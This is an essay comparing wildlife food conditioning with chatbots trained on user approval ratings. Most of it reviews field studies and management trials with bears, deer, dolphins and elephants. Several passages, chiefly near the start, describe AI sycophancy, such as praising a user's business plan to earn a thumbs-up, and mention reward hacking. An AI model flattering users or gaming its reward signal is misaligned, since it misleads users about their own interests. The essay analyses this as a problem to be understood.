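# How casual user rewards in deployment can condition unwanted AI behaviour

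## How animals and chatbots learn from the people they meet

Wild animals that get food from people tend to come back for more. AI chatbots may change in a similar way when their developers train them on signs of users' approval. On the Transfăgărășan, a road over the Carpathian mountains in Romania, at least 20 brown bears came out of the forest in three hours one morning and approached motorists who had stopped to feed them and take selfies, according to Reuters' *Romania expands bear cull, critics say enforcement gaps persist* (2026). Signs along the road warn that feeding is illegal and carries heavy fines. Drivers who feed a bear to get a photograph don't intend to train it.

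Someone might show a business plan to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, read in reply that the plan is brilliant, and tap the thumbs-up button. The tap is as casual as the snack, and it may have a wider effect than the user imagines, because OpenAI has used such ratings to train its models, most notably in an April 2025 update that it withdrew within days. Researchers call this flattery sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Both cases raise the question of whether many people, each giving a small reward for private reasons, can teach behaviour that hardly any of them would choose, and if so, what undoes it.

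### Reinforcement, extinction, habituation and food conditioning

Psychologists call learning from the consequences of one's own actions operant conditioning. Donoso, Packheiser and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures to extinction*, credit the psychologist B. F. Skinner with the principle that an action becomes more likely in similar situations if reinforcement follows it, and less likely if none does. Reinforcement is any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. *Reinforcement*, a glossary entry from IUPAC, the international union of chemists, defines it as positive when it supplies something desirable and negative when it removes or withholds something unpleasant, while a stimulus that reduces a behaviour is a punishment. The entry's phrase "use of a stimulus" suggests that somebody applies the stimulus on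 purpose. The wider sense, which depends only on the effect, is more useful here because the bear learns even though the motorist has no such purpose.

Approval can reinforce people's behaviour. Lancaster University's *Positive reinforcement* lists "social reinforcers", meaning expressions of approval for a particular behaviour, alongside money and tokens. A thumbs-up resembles a social reinforcer, but it can act as one only if a developer uses the rating to change the chatbot.

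In research on learning, extinction is the fading of a learned behaviour once it no longer brings a reward. Peschken, Hahn and colleagues (2025) studied it in seven pigeons in *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*. The birds walked and flew about a four-armed arena with small touchscreens near the floor. On each trial they could peck one of two symbols, only one of which produced a food pellet. They took about 22 trials to learn a new pair, defined as 85% correct choices. The researchers then moved the task to another arm, changed the screen colour and stopped giving food. The birds stopped choosing the previously rewarded symbol after about 26 trials on average. When the researchers brought back either the old location or the old screen colour, still without food, the pigeons began pecking that symbol again.

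Psychologists call that return renewal, and it means that extinction had suppressed the behaviour without erasing it. In *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026) describe two triggers other than a change of surroundings. An extinguished behaviour can reappear after time away from the unrewarded situation, or when a newer, alternative behaviour is no longer rewarded.

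Food conditioning means learning, through food rewards, to seek food from people or their property. Habituation requires no reward. It is the loss of a response, such as fear of people, after repeated exposure without consequence. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, add that the decline must come from learning to ignore the stimulus, not from tiredness. A bear that no longer runs from passing cars has habituated to them.

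Newspapers and even wildlife agencies confuse food conditioning with habituation. Lackey, Telesco and colleagues (2025) define the terms separately in *Changing the narrative on human–bear conflicts by standardizing bear management terms*. All ten have served on the management committee of the International Association for Bear Research and Management. By their definitions, a food-conditioned bear has learned to associate people, their activities, the places they use or their food containers with human food, after repeatedly getting such food without substantial negative consequence. A habituated bear shows little or no overt reaction to people after repeated exposure without substantial consequence. The difference is whether the bear has gained something from people. Lackey and colleagues therefore object to a newspaper's remark that a bear "will get habituated to the food", and to a Californian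 press release about a "severely food-habituated bear".

Early studies of dangerous bears dealt with animals that had both lost their fear of people and learned to expect food, and managers came to treat the two as one condition, according to *Managing human-habituated bears to enhance survival, habitat effectiveness, and public viewing* (Gunther, Wilmot and colleagues, 2018). But a bear can be habituated, food-conditioned or both. In Yellowstone National Park in the United States, bears that ignored people but ate only natural food began to appear in roadside meadows in the early 1980s. Between 1990 and 2017 the park recorded 14,251 traffic jams around such bears, and no bear attacked the visitors who had stopped to look. Rangers helped prevent attacks by attending most of these jams, keeping people about 100 metres back and preventing feeding, so the record shows how habituated bears behave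 near a supervised crowd. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that a bear without fear must be after food.

Habituation can also harm the bears. *Habituated Grizzly Bears* (Gunther, Wilmot and colleagues, 2015) reports that in neighbouring Grand Teton National Park, at least 3 of 13 known cubs of habituated mothers died in circumstances that habituation may have made worse. A hunter shot one of them at close range outside the park.

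The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A chatbot that flatters its users may have learned to do so from its training text or from example answers supplied by the developer, rather than from users' rewards. Showing that user rewards conditioned a behaviour requires tracing the behaviour back to those rewards, which takes some knowledge of how developers build these systems.

### How a company trains a chatbot

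A chatbot is built on a language model, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights determine which words the program is likely to produce after any given text. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. For example, after "the bears came out of the", the model should give "forest" a high probability. If it does not, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make "forest" more likely. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

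OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company carried out the later training steps for ChatGPT. After pretraining, the model goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it trains on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI gives the model a prompt, rates the responses it writes, and adjusts the weights so that responses like the higher-rated ones become more likely and those like the lower-rated ones less likely.

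The ratings come from many measures, which OpenAI calls reward signals. They include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The company also decides how much each signal counts. Since no person could score every response in a long training run, developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people would rate a response. Its score replaces the human rating. Any such substitute allows reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise the measured reward in a way its designers did not intend.

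Reinforcement is similar in animals and chatbots in that a consequence makes the preceding behaviour more likely. But the reward in a training run is only a number that the training program uses to adjust the model's weights. The model doesn't need to enjoy the reward or want another for this process to work.

A larger difference is when the learning happens. A bear learns each time it eats at the roadside, whereas a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed while people talk to it. Praise can still affect the next reply in the same conversation, because the model processes the conversation so far before each answer, but a new conversation starts from the same weights. Extinction therefore has no direct counterpart in a model with fixed weights. If every user stopped rewarding flattery, the model would keep flattering until somebody retrained or replaced it.

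### Three routes from a user's reward to later behaviour

User feedback means signals from ordinary users of a system already in service. It is explicit when the user deliberately gives an opinion, with a thumbs-up, an emoji reaction or a choice between two answers shown side by side. It is implicit when the developer infers an opinion from something the user does for another reason, such as keeping a suggested edit, complaining in the chat or coming back the next day. When OpenAI tried a new model on a small number of users in 2025, it looked at both explicit feedback (thumbs and side-by-side preferences) and implicit feedback (patterns of use).

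Bears also get both kinds of reward. A resident of the Romanian town of Predeal told Reuters that a bear comes to the rubbish containers near his home almost every evening. People don't fill those containers to feed bears. Lackey and colleagues use the term "human-provided attractant" for anything a person provides, intentionally or not, that draws a bear into an area, including garbage, bird feeders and antifreeze. Chatbots get a similar unintended reward from implicit feedback, which is probably harder for users to withhold than a rating because they may not know they are giving it.

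Either kind of feedback can change what a chatbot does later by three routes.

The most direct route is pooled training, in which the developer collects ratings from many users, turns them into a reward signal and uses it to train the next version. Each rating has a tiny effect, but that effect reaches everyone who uses the new version, including people who never rated anything. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year to May 2025, so a rating might take weeks or months to affect any answer. Ratings can also shape a model's behaviour without being used in training. If a company tests a candidate model on some of its users and releases it because they liked it, their approval has selected the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

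Assistant memory has a narrower effect. The system stores text about a user or past work and later adds it to the model's input, without changing the weights. If a user once told the assistant to be more encouraging, it may keep encouraging that user for months without treating other users differently. OpenAI reported that memory had in some cases made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy.

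Frequent retraining on live use would come closest to how the roadside bear learns. This is a form of continual learning, in which a deployed system is repeatedly updated from its own use. It relies on the same kinds of signal as pooled training but updates the model faster. When updates are only hours or days apart, each version's answers soon shape the reactions that train the next, and reviewers have less time to notice drift between versions.

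### Three claims to carry over from wildlife

The comparison between fed animals and rated chatbots is a hypothesis. What happens to bears gives a reason to look for the same pattern in AI, and is no evidence that the pattern exists there. Put so that evidence can count for or against it, the hypothesis comes to three claims:

1. Many people who do not coordinate can train a behaviour that nobody wants.
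2. The harm arrives after the reward.
3. Removal of the animal, or of the model, is the only fix.

People can train a bear without coordinating if they simply keep feeding it. For users to train a chatbot this way, three more conditions must hold. Their ratings must tend to favour the same behaviour, because ratings given for unrelated reasons would largely cancel out. The developer must use those ratings in training. And the other reward signals, for accuracy or safety, must be too weak to counteract the users' shared tendency. The company can therefore stop users' rewards from shaping the chatbot, whereas a park ranger cannot stop a bear from learning from the food it gets. This difference is the most serious reason to doubt that the comparison holds.

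The delay between reward and harm makes a bad reward hard to recognise, and the person harmed may not be the one who gave it. In June 2026 officials had a bear shot after it attacked a Swiss tourist on the Transfăgărășan. They first assumed that the tourist had fed it, then established that he had not (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Another bear shot on Romania’s Transfăgărășan mountain road after attacking Swiss tourist*). The case is consistent with the claim but does not prove it, because the account does not show that earlier visitors had taught this bear to expect food. Harm can also follow soon after the reward. A Bulgarian tourist on the same road threw food to a bear from his car and was seriously injured shortly afterwards, according to La Nación's *Turista alimentó a una osa desde su automóvil*. A chatbot user may give a business plan a thumbs-up within seconds and see the business fail perhaps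 a year later, when it is too late to rate the plan.

In practice, the authorities turn to removing bears. Dumitrescu's *Romanian authorities begin relocation of bears populating famous Transfăgărășan road* reported that officials said they would relocate every bear that came to the road to beg for food, starting with the most dangerous. In April 2026 Romanian lawmakers doubled the yearly hunting quota to nearly 900 bears. Critics told Reuters that hunters would target large trophy animals deep in the forest rather than the mothers and cubs that come into towns for food.

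For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a rollback, in which the developer replaces a deployed model with an earlier saved version, whereas a ranger cannot restore a bear to how it was before people fed it. Lackey and colleagues reject the belief that removing "the bear" solves the public's problem, and they want agencies to talk instead about how people cause it. Their objection would also apply to a developer who rolled back a model and then trained its successor on the same ratings.

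## What long-term observation of fed animals shows

Field biologists have followed some populations of fed animals for decades, identifying individuals by ear tags, photographs or DNA. Their records are mainly relevant to the claims about uncoordinated training and delayed harm.

### How separate feeders produce a shared habit

Phoenix Park, a walled park of 7 square kilometres in Dublin, has about 600 fallow deer and some 10 million visitors a year. The authorities forbid feeding the deer, but it has become popular. About 24% of the deer beg consistently and the rest beg occasionally or rarely, according to the British Ecological Society's *Feeding wildlife drives artificial selection of harassment behaviour*, an account of the first study of the habit. Regular beggars get bread, crisps and biscuits as well as carrots and apples, so their diet differs sharply from that of deer in the same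 herd that rarely beg.

Biologists at University College Dublin tag newborn fawns every June so that they can follow individual deer. Whenever they watch a herd, they record which tagged deer approach visitors and which do not, so they can tell whether the same deer keep begging. *Approaching humans for food is a behavior transmitted from mothers to offspring* (Faull, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that lasting differences between individuals account for about half of the variation in begging (0.49, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.57). Deer also begged more when more people were available to feed them, and older deer begged more than younger ones. The rise with age fits with deer learning from repeated rewards, though it would also appear if beggars lived longer.

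Animals can learn one lesson from many unconnected people if they do not tell those people apart. Goumas, Boogert and colleagues (2022), in *Predator or provider?*, simulated 500 animals that kept meeting people drawn at random from a population of 100. Some of the people offered food, some did harm and some ignored the animals. Each animal started with a probability *P* of 0.5 of fleeing from the next person. Whenever it stayed, the program updated that probability:

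new *P* = (1 − *W*) × old *P* + *W* × *L*

*W* is the weight of the latest meeting, and *L* is 1 if the person did harm and 0 otherwise. With *W* at 0.1, one person who feeds the animal a biscuit lowers *P* from 0.50 to 0.45. Ten meetings, each with a different feeder, lower it to about 0.17. Each feeder has made little difference, but the animal now runs from hardly anyone. The equation doesn't distinguish feeding the animal from ignoring it, so it covers habituation as well as food conditioning. The simulated animals also cannot beg. The equation illustrates how small rewards could add up, but it is not evidence that they did so in Dublin.

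Some people feed wild animals without knowing it. In Sarasota Bay, Florida, anglers often have to release fish that are too small or of the wrong species, and dolphins have learned to wait for these fish. Christiansen, McHugh and colleagues (2016), in *Food provisioning increases the risk of injury*, used records of more than 32,000 sightings of dolphin groups there between 1993 and 2014. They permanently classed a dolphin as "conditioned" the first time anyone saw it beg, accept food, scavenge, patrol around people who were fishing, steal bait or catch, or feed around fixed gear such as crab traps. Lackey and colleagues use a stricter definition of food conditioning, which requires repeated feeding.

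By this measure, 25 dolphins were already conditioned before 1993. By the end of 2014 the cumulative total, which includes dolphins that had since died, was 190, or 16.6% of all the dolphins researchers had identified. Deliberate feeding, which United States law forbids, centred on a few dolphins in the south of the Sarasota area. Unintended feeding through fishing, such as when an angler follows the rules and throws back a small fish, was more common and in some years involved up to about a fifth of the resident dolphins.

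At Udawalawe National Park in Sri Lanka, people feed wild elephants deliberately and on a larger scale. *The elephant at the fence* (2020) reports that more than a thousand people a day came to the park's electric fence to watch the elephants and feed them, mostly with fruit and vegetables. Shermin de Silva, a biologist at the University of California San Diego, and colleagues later studied 18 years of such encounters and identified 66 males that begged at the fence, between 9 and 15% of the males in the area, according to the university's *Don't Feed the Animals*.

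Some deer, dolphins and elephants thus came to seek food from people who were not coordinating with each other. But most animals in each population did not take up the habit, which needs explaining.

### How begging passes from one animal to another

Begging may run in families. If it also helps deer raise more young, it could spread through a herd even if visitors fed the deer no more than before.

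The Dublin team has evidence of such an advantage. In their first study, which covered 134 fawns, mothers that begged consistently had heavier fawns than mothers that rarely approached visitors. In *Does artificial feeding impact neonate growth rates in a large free-ranging mammal?*, Griffin, Haigh and colleagues (2023) then weighed 170 fawns of 107 mothers, catching many of the fawns more than once to measure their growth. The fawns of keen beggars were heavier and gained weight faster, although the researchers had considered that a doe that spends her day pursuing visitors might neglect her young. The difference was small. At the average age of capture, a typical female fawn weighed about 5.6 kg, and a mother one standard deviation higher on the begging scale had a fawn about 0.14 kg heavier. By comparison, males outweighed females by about 0.4 kg. Still, heavier fawns tend to survive better,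 so even a slight advantage might matter over several generations.

Faull and colleagues mainly asked whether the young also take after their mothers. They followed 255 fawns of 146 mothers, using nearly 12,000 records of whether a given deer begged on a given occasion. They matched a fawn with its mother only after at least two separate observations of the pair suckling, grooming or walking closely together. Fawns of frequent beggars tended to become beggars. The team estimated the heritability of begging at 0.35 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.54), which would mean that genetic differences between animals account for about a third of the variation in begging.

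The true genetic share may be much lower. Faull and colleagues did not know who the fathers were, and a fawn gets both genes and upbringing from its mother. If she feeds it richer milk or leads it to the visitors every day, their statistical method can attribute the resulting similarity to genes. The researchers therefore call 0.35 an upper bound and say that their study cannot separate genes, maternal effects and social learning (learning from other animals). Separating them would require swapping newborn fawns between begging and non-begging mothers.

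Research on black bears seems to contradict the deer result. In *Using genetic relatedness to investigate the development of conflict behavior* (2008), Breck, Williams and colleagues combined DNA and behavioural records for 116 bears from Yosemite National Park and the Lake Tahoe Basin. If bears inherited a taste for human food or learned it from their mothers, the food-conditioned bears should have been more closely related to one another than to the rest. The team found little sign of that. They also used the DNA to identify nine pairs of mother and offspring, and in five pairs the mother and offspring had different habits (Wildlife Conservation Society, *When bears steal human food, mom's not to blame*, 2008).

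Nine pairs are very few, and a larger study published in the same year suggests why so many of them did not match. Mazur and Seher (2008), in *Socially learned foraging behaviour in wild black bears, Ursus americanus*, followed cubs in Yosemite and Sequoia National Parks from 1995 to 2006 and recorded where each mother raised them:

| Mother | Where she raised the cubs | Cubs | Later habit of most cubs |
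|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-foraging | In the wild | 20 | 18 foraged in the wild |
| Food-conditioned | In the wild | 31 | 26 foraged in the wild |
| Food-conditioned | On human food | 48 | 39 kept eating human food |

Where cubs were raised mattered more than their mother's own history. A food-conditioned bear that raised her cubs away from campsites usually had cubs that left human food alone. Although upbringing had a strong effect, 37 of the 99 cubs ended up with habits different from their mothers'. At that rate, a sample of nine pairs would contain at least five mismatches about one time in five by chance alone. The finding of Breck and colleagues is therefore compatible with a good deal of learning from mothers, and they concluded only that such learning or inheritance could not be the whole explanation.

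In *Use of genetics to investigate socially learned foraging behavior*, Hopkins (2013) concluded that cubs in Yosemite learn to eat human food mainly from their mothers, though some bears discover it for themselves after leaving their mothers. He found no support for genetic inheritance of the behavior.

Researchers studying grizzly bears in Alberta, Canada, could identify the bears' fathers, which allowed a comparison that the deer study lacked. A male grizzly passes on his genes but does not raise his cubs. If genes caused the behaviour, the offspring of troublesome fathers should be troublesome more often than other bears. *Nature vs. Nurture* (Morehouse, Graves and colleagues, 2016) defined "problem bears" as those that had damaged property, eaten human food, attacked livestock or pets, or come into conflict with people. About 30% of the offspring of problem fathers were problem bears,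 much the same as among all offspring with known fathers. Five of the eight offspring of problem mothers were problem bears, compared with 18 of the 68 offspring of other mothers. This points to learning rather than genes, although only eight bears in the sample had problem mothers, and the study grouped bears that killed cattle with those that ate rubbish.

Access to food probably explains why the deer and bear findings differ. Fawns in Phoenix Park spend their first months in herds that gather where visitors bring food, so nearly all of them have the chance to beg, and differences between families can show. A bear cub may grow up far from any campsite, whatever its mother used to do, and a young bear whose mother never sought human food can find an open bin by itself. The deer result also doesn't imply that every fawn copies its mother, since even the upper bound for heritability leaves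 about two thirds of the variation to other causes.

Dolphins seem to learn from companions as well. Christiansen and colleagues studied 524 dolphins in Sarasota Bay and calculated what share of each dolphin's company was conditioned. The share over the preceding two years accounted for about 36% of the variation in which dolphins became conditioned. This is better evidence of learning than a finding that conditioned dolphins swim together, because the company came before the conditioning. But dolphins that keep company also visit the same places, so they may have become conditioned by meeting the same anglers rather than by learning from each other.

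The researchers tried to measure that contact directly by estimating how often each dolphin came near boats, crab pots and fishing lines. They found no significant relationship between this exposure and conditioning. But they had exposure data for only two years, which left a sample of 42. The effect of companions was not significant in that sample either, so the test could easily have missed an effect of exposure too. Christiansen and colleagues point out that some contact with people must be necessary for conditioning, because people are the source of the food.

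If begging does pass between animals, the first feeders also influence animals they never fed. That would weaken the claim that removing the begging animal is the cure, because its companions would still have the habit.

### Injury, death and delay

Christiansen and colleagues examined the records of 404 Sarasota dolphins and found that 75 (18.6%) had injuries from encounters with people. Conditioned dolphins were significantly more likely to have such an injury than unconditioned dolphins of the same age. The comparison accounted for age because older dolphins have had more time to get hurt. However, age and conditioning together explained only 9% of the variation in injury, so conditioning is one of many risks.

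The injuries suggest that looking for food around anglers endangers dolphins because they spend more time among hooks, lines and propellers. Of the 83 injured dolphins observed over the whole period, 57 had become entangled in fishing gear, 17 had collided with boats and 16 had swallowed gear. A few had more than one kind of injury. About 35% of the cases ended in death or required a rescue. In Hakai Magazine's *Stop Feeding the Dolphins*, the marine biologist Kylee DiMaggio, who led another study in the bay, calls encounters with recreational fishing the leading cause of death there.

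Around Udawalawe, elephants that tourists attracted to the park's southern boundary have killed or injured several people, and at least three elephants have been killed, UC San Diego reports. Other elephants have swallowed plastic bags along with the food. Some break through the fence and reach crops outside, so feeding can harm farmers who have never fed an elephant. In the Sigur region of southern India, de Silva's co-authors observed 11 males that tourists fed. Four died from what the researchers suspect were human causes, and one later returned to natural foraging with the help of managers. Four deaths among 11 elephants is a heavy toll, but calculating how much feeding added to it would require the death rate of unfed males.

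Most of the harm in Dublin is still only predicted. The mothers that beg have done well so far, judging by their fawns' weight. Laura Griffin, who led the first study, warned that within ten years the park could have deer that "consistently harass people", because feeding favours the boldest deer. Something similar has happened in the Japanese city of Nara, where free-roaming deer that attract many tourists injured more than 200 people in 2019.

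The clearest example of delayed harm comes from a forecast for dolphins off Bunbury in Western Australia. Valeria Senigaglia and colleagues used ten years of observations to simulate the population's next 100 years with and without feeding. The simulation applied birth and death rates year by year to estimate how often the population would die out. Feeding doubled the probability of extinction, according to an announcement by QUT (2026), the Australian university where Senigaglia works. The simulated fed and unfed populations looked much alike for the first few years, and the difference became evident only after about a decade.

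The delay makes sense if feeding mainly affects the young. Earlier research had linked feeding to lower reproduction and poorer calf survival. Losing one calf hardly changes a population of 350, but that calf would have had calves of its own, so the loss grows over generations. An official who compared the population before and after three years of feeding might well conclude that feeding was harmless.

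These results come from a simulation and depend on the assumption that rates measured over one decade will hold for the next ten. QUT reports that the probability doubles but doesn't give the probability itself, so the increase could be small or large. Without protective measures, the researchers expect the population to fall from 350 to 8 in 100 years. Feeding speeds up this decline, but the decline has several other causes, and a likely outbreak of morbillivirus, a dolphin disease, would do much more damage than feeding.

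The field evidence supports a limited version of the claim about delay. Harm can come long after the reward and be invisible at first, but it does not always come. In Dublin, the first measurable effect of begging was apparently a benefit to the deer.

### What observation cannot show

All these studies compare animals that take food from people with animals that don't, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Faull and colleagues have unusually direct evidence of this. They caught each fawn soon after birth, weighed it in a bag, then opened the bag and timed how long the fawn took to get up or leave. Some bolted at once, while others stayed for more than ten seconds. The team takes staying longer as a sign of boldness. Among 554 fawns, those that stayed longer were more likely to beg when they grew up. Heart rate during handling, a second measure of how the fawns coped with people,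 did not predict begging.

The team ran this test while the fawns were still hiding in the vegetation, before they had joined the herd and met visitors, so part of the difference between beggars and other deer existed before visitors had fed them. This also complicates the finding about heavier fawns. Griffin and colleagues argue that food from visitors was the only difference in the mothers' diets, because all the mothers had access to the same grazing. But earlier work in the park found that fawns that stayed longer after release went on to forage more efficiently in their first year. If such fawns grow into does that are better at both finding grass and begging, some of their fawns' extra weight may have come from the grass.

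People also choose which elephants to feed. Naturally calm and innovative elephants are the most likely to attract feeders, according to *Don't feed the elephant!*, an account of de Silva's study in the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror. A tourist with bananas will understandably choose the elephant that stands quietly at the fence. That elephant then looks like proof that bananas make elephants approach people, even though it was given the bananas because it was already calm.

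Other influences on the animals' behaviour may change at the same time as the feeding. The number of conditioned dolphins in Sarasota Bay began to rise quickly in 2005 and 2006, just after a severe red tide, a bloom of toxic algae, had killed many of the fish they normally eat. Christiansen and colleagues found a weak tendency for conditioning to be more common after years with few fish, but with only ten years of data they could not rule out chance. Dolphins may have first approached anglers because they were hungry, then kept returning because they got fish. To tell how much each cause contributed, researchers would have to take the food away and see what the animals do, because long observation alone cannot separate the two.

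Press coverage also skews the evidence towards animals that beg persistently. Rambo, a male elephant at Udawalawe, begged from tourists for more than a decade and became a local celebrity before he disappeared in 2023. De Silva told the Daily Mirror that his story shows how a rare behaviour can spread from one animal through a population. That may have happened, but tourists and newspapers pay more attention to an elephant that begs every day than to one that takes a banana once and wanders off. The Sarasota records include the less conspicuous animals. Christiansen and colleagues examined 42 conditioned dolphins that researchers had seen often enough to judge. On average, these dolphins were interacting with people in only 3.5% of sightings, and the highest rate for any of them was below 11%. In the years after they first took food, 18 of them did it more and more often, and the other 24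 did it less.

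## What happened when managers tried to stop or reverse food conditioning

Wildlife managers have had more chance than field biologists to see what fed animals do when the food stops. They have tried locking food away, persuading people not to leave it out, rationing it, punishing the animals, moving them and killing them. Most trials involve American black bears. The trials vary a good deal in quality, and only some compared the treated bears or streets with similar untreated ones.

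### Taking the food away

Signor (2009), in *Investigating Methods to Reduce Black Bear (Ursus americanus) Visitation*, put 300 grams of baked goods at each of 22 sites in the La Sal Mountains of Utah for about four weeks, then stopped baiting half of them. Over the next four weeks, bear activity fell significantly at the sites without bait. This is extinction of a learned behaviour in wild bears, but after only about a month of feeding. Bears that have raided bins for years may take longer to stop.

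Removing all the food from a town is harder. Durango, Colorado, has about 18,000 residents and is surrounded by good bear habitat. Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Ecological and Social Outcomes of a Bear-Proofing Experiment*, picked two pairs of neighbourhoods there and randomly chose one in each pair to get free bear-resistant bins. They handed out 1,110 bins in 2013 and 2014. Each July they also went door to door to remind people to lock the bins, and they left warnings where they found rubbish strewn about. For two summers before the bins arrived and four summers afterwards, they patrolled the streets early on collection days and recorded every house where an animal had got into the rubbish.

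Before the change, the neighbourhoods due to get bins had about 62 incidents a year and the others about 67. Afterwards, incidents fell to 45 a year in the neighbourhoods with new bins and rose to about 94 in the others. Allowing for differences between the north and south of the city and for the yearly supply of acorns and berries, the team estimated that incidents were 60% lower where people had the new bins.

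Most of that gap came from a rise in incidents in the neighbourhoods without new bins. The fall in the neighbourhoods with new bins was small and not statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues suspect that bears had learned to forage where ordinary bins remained. If so, the new bins moved some of the raids to other streets instead of preventing them, and the 60% figure overstates the benefit to the city as a whole.

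The bins also had two latches that residents had to close by hand. On average 71% of homes in the neighbourhoods with new bins secured their rubbish, compared with 51% elsewhere. The yearly chance of an incident at a given house was 11% on blocks where one household in ten complied with the rules, and 2% where nine in ten did. Most of the improvement came before compliance reached about 60%, which suggests that a town can get most of the benefit without every resident taking part. But the researchers randomly assigned the bins but not compliance, so blocks with high compliance may have differed in other ways.

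*Bears avoid residential neighborhoods* (2025) uses location data from collared female bears to estimate that the probability of a bear using the streets with new bins fell from about 12% in 2013 to 8% in 2016, while it rose slightly for the other streets. We would expect a gradual decline if bears were learning that certain streets no longer provided food. However, only seven bears provided data on how they responded to the bins, and researchers had tracked just three of those both before the change and for several years after it. All three shifted towards the streets with ordinary bins. These bears seem to have stopped looking for rubbish on particular streets but not elsewhere, much as the pigeons' extinction held only in the place where they had learned it.

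Natural food was moderate or good in all four years after the bins arrived, so the experiment could not show whether locked bins keep bears away in years like 2012, when acorns and berries failed.

Yosemite has a much longer record. Jack Hopkins and colleagues estimated what the park's bears had eaten over the past century from forms of carbon and nitrogen in hair and bone, which differ between human food and wild food. UC Santa Cruz's *Yosemite bears and human food* (2014) gives the averages for bears that ate human food:

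| Period | Human food in diet | Conditions in the park |
|---|---|---|
| 1915–1919 | 13% | Bears fed at rubbish dumps, and staff often killed troublesome ones |
| 1928–1939 | 27% | Staff fed bears in front of visitors |
| 1975–1985 | 35% | Official feeding had ended, and bears raided campgrounds and hotels |
| 2001–2007 | 13% | The park had installed bear-resistant storage and enforced its use |

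After Yosemite closed its last official feeding area in 1971, bears found human food elsewhere. Their use of human food fell later, after new funding in 1999 paid for storage containers, enforcement and a team to help visitors comply. The funding also paid for more staff to manage problem bears, so Yosemite did not test the effect of locking up food alone.

The researchers sampled different bears in each period, so the fall could mean that individual bears changed their diet or that old raiders died and fewer young bears took up the habit. Hopkins believes that a bear used to human food will keep looking for it, which would favour the second explanation. But in 2001, only three years after the worst year for incidents, most of the park's bears seemed to biologists to be behaving like wild animals again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's Back to Berries for Yosemite's Bears*. Three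 years is a short time for one generation of bears to replace another, so some individuals had probably changed. Heather Johnson, who led the Durango research, also saw bears return to wild food in good years after relying on human food in bad ones. The Wildlife Society's *Colorado study may change bear management practices* reports that some travelled 15 miles to find human food and then went home.

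Yosemite had about 1,600 bear incidents in 1998 and 76 in 2015, according to the National Park Service's *Human-Bear Incidents Reach Record Low in Yosemite National Park*. Keeping incidents low takes constant work. *Bear Facts*, a later Park Service bulletin, reported that incidents were 91% below the same point in 1998 but nearly four times the level of 2019, the best year. Many of the bears had got into food lockers that people had left open or badly latched.

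A strong bear can also get into bear-resistant equipment. Yellowstone National Park's *Human-Bear Conflict Report* (2026) reports lockers at 1,664 of the park's 1,914 campsites, including 114 that staff installed in 2025. In spring 2025, a 400-pound grizzly overturned several bear-resistant dumpsters in Yellowstone and reached the rubbish inside. Staff trapped and killed it, according to the National Park Service's *Food-conditioned grizzly bear trapped and killed in Yellowstone National Park* (2025).

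### Teaching and policing people

Since bins work only if people close them, many agencies run education campaigns. Baruch-Mordo, Breck and colleagues (2011), in *The Carrot or the Stick?*, tested this approach in Aspen, another Colorado town, where local law already required people to secure their rubbish. They put signs in English and Spanish on the dumpsters of 34 housing complexes and left 34 others without signs. Violations fell in both groups, and the signs made little difference. The researchers point out that without the second group, they could have wrongly credited the signs with the drop. The signs also gave a web address, but the researchers recorded only one visit to the site.

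Volunteers then visited about nine in ten homes in two neighbourhoods. They left leaflets, and they spoke to residents at 36% of the homes in one neighbourhood and 25% in the other. Bears could get at rubbish there as often as in two neighbourhoods that the volunteers had not visited.

Enforcement did somewhat better. Daily police patrols of two alleys in the business district had little effect while officers issued almost no notices. When the officers began taping written warnings to badly secured dumpsters, the probability of a violation at those dumpsters fell by about 40%. That figure comes from only 18 dumpsters, which officers picked because they were in violation, so some would probably have improved by the next inspection anyway. The researchers found no effect across the patrolled alleys as a whole. Results in Durango were similar but also inconclusive. Johnson's team left 121 warnings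 there over four summers, and only nine addresses received more than one in the same year.

Aspen also shows how easily people can credit a measure that didn't work. After a bad year in 2007, the authorities ran an education campaign and passed emergency rules. Few people reported conflicts in 2008, and some concluded that the measures had worked. But the researchers found that violations were still common and that collared bears had shifted to areas outside the town.

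### Rationing the food

At Monkey Mia, a beach in Western Australia, managers let feeding continue under strict rules. People have fed wild bottlenose dolphins there since at least the 1960s. After 1989 the authorities stopped people from feeding males, which had become aggressive towards people and other dolphins. Since 1994 they have allowed people to feed no more than five adult females (*Elevated Calf Mortality and Long-Term Responses of Wild Bottlenose Dolphins*, 2021). Each female gets at most 2 kg of fish a day, and usually less, to keep handouts below a tenth of her expected diet. Feeding stops at noon, and nobody may touch the animals.

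After the rules changed, nearly 90% of the calves survived, whereas in the 1990s about 90% died if their mothers spent most of the day feeding at the beach, according to Hakai Magazine's *When Dolphin Moms Are Fed by People, Their Babies Suffer*. But Foroughirad and Mann (2013), in *Long-term impacts of fish provisioning on the behavior and survival*, found that the calves still rested less, had less chance to nurse and spent more time apart from their mothers than other calves. Even after weaning, when nobody fed them, the young of fed mothers kept to much smaller home ranges than the young of unfed mothers.

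The 2021 study compared only six fed females with 21 others that used the same seagrass habitat. A marine heatwave in 2011 destroyed much of that seagrass, and between 2016 and 2020 many more calves died in both groups. Still, Monkey Mia is good evidence that managers can reduce the harm from food conditioning without ending the conditioning. The dolphins still get fish at the beach, so there is no reason to expect them to stop coming.

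### Punishing the animals

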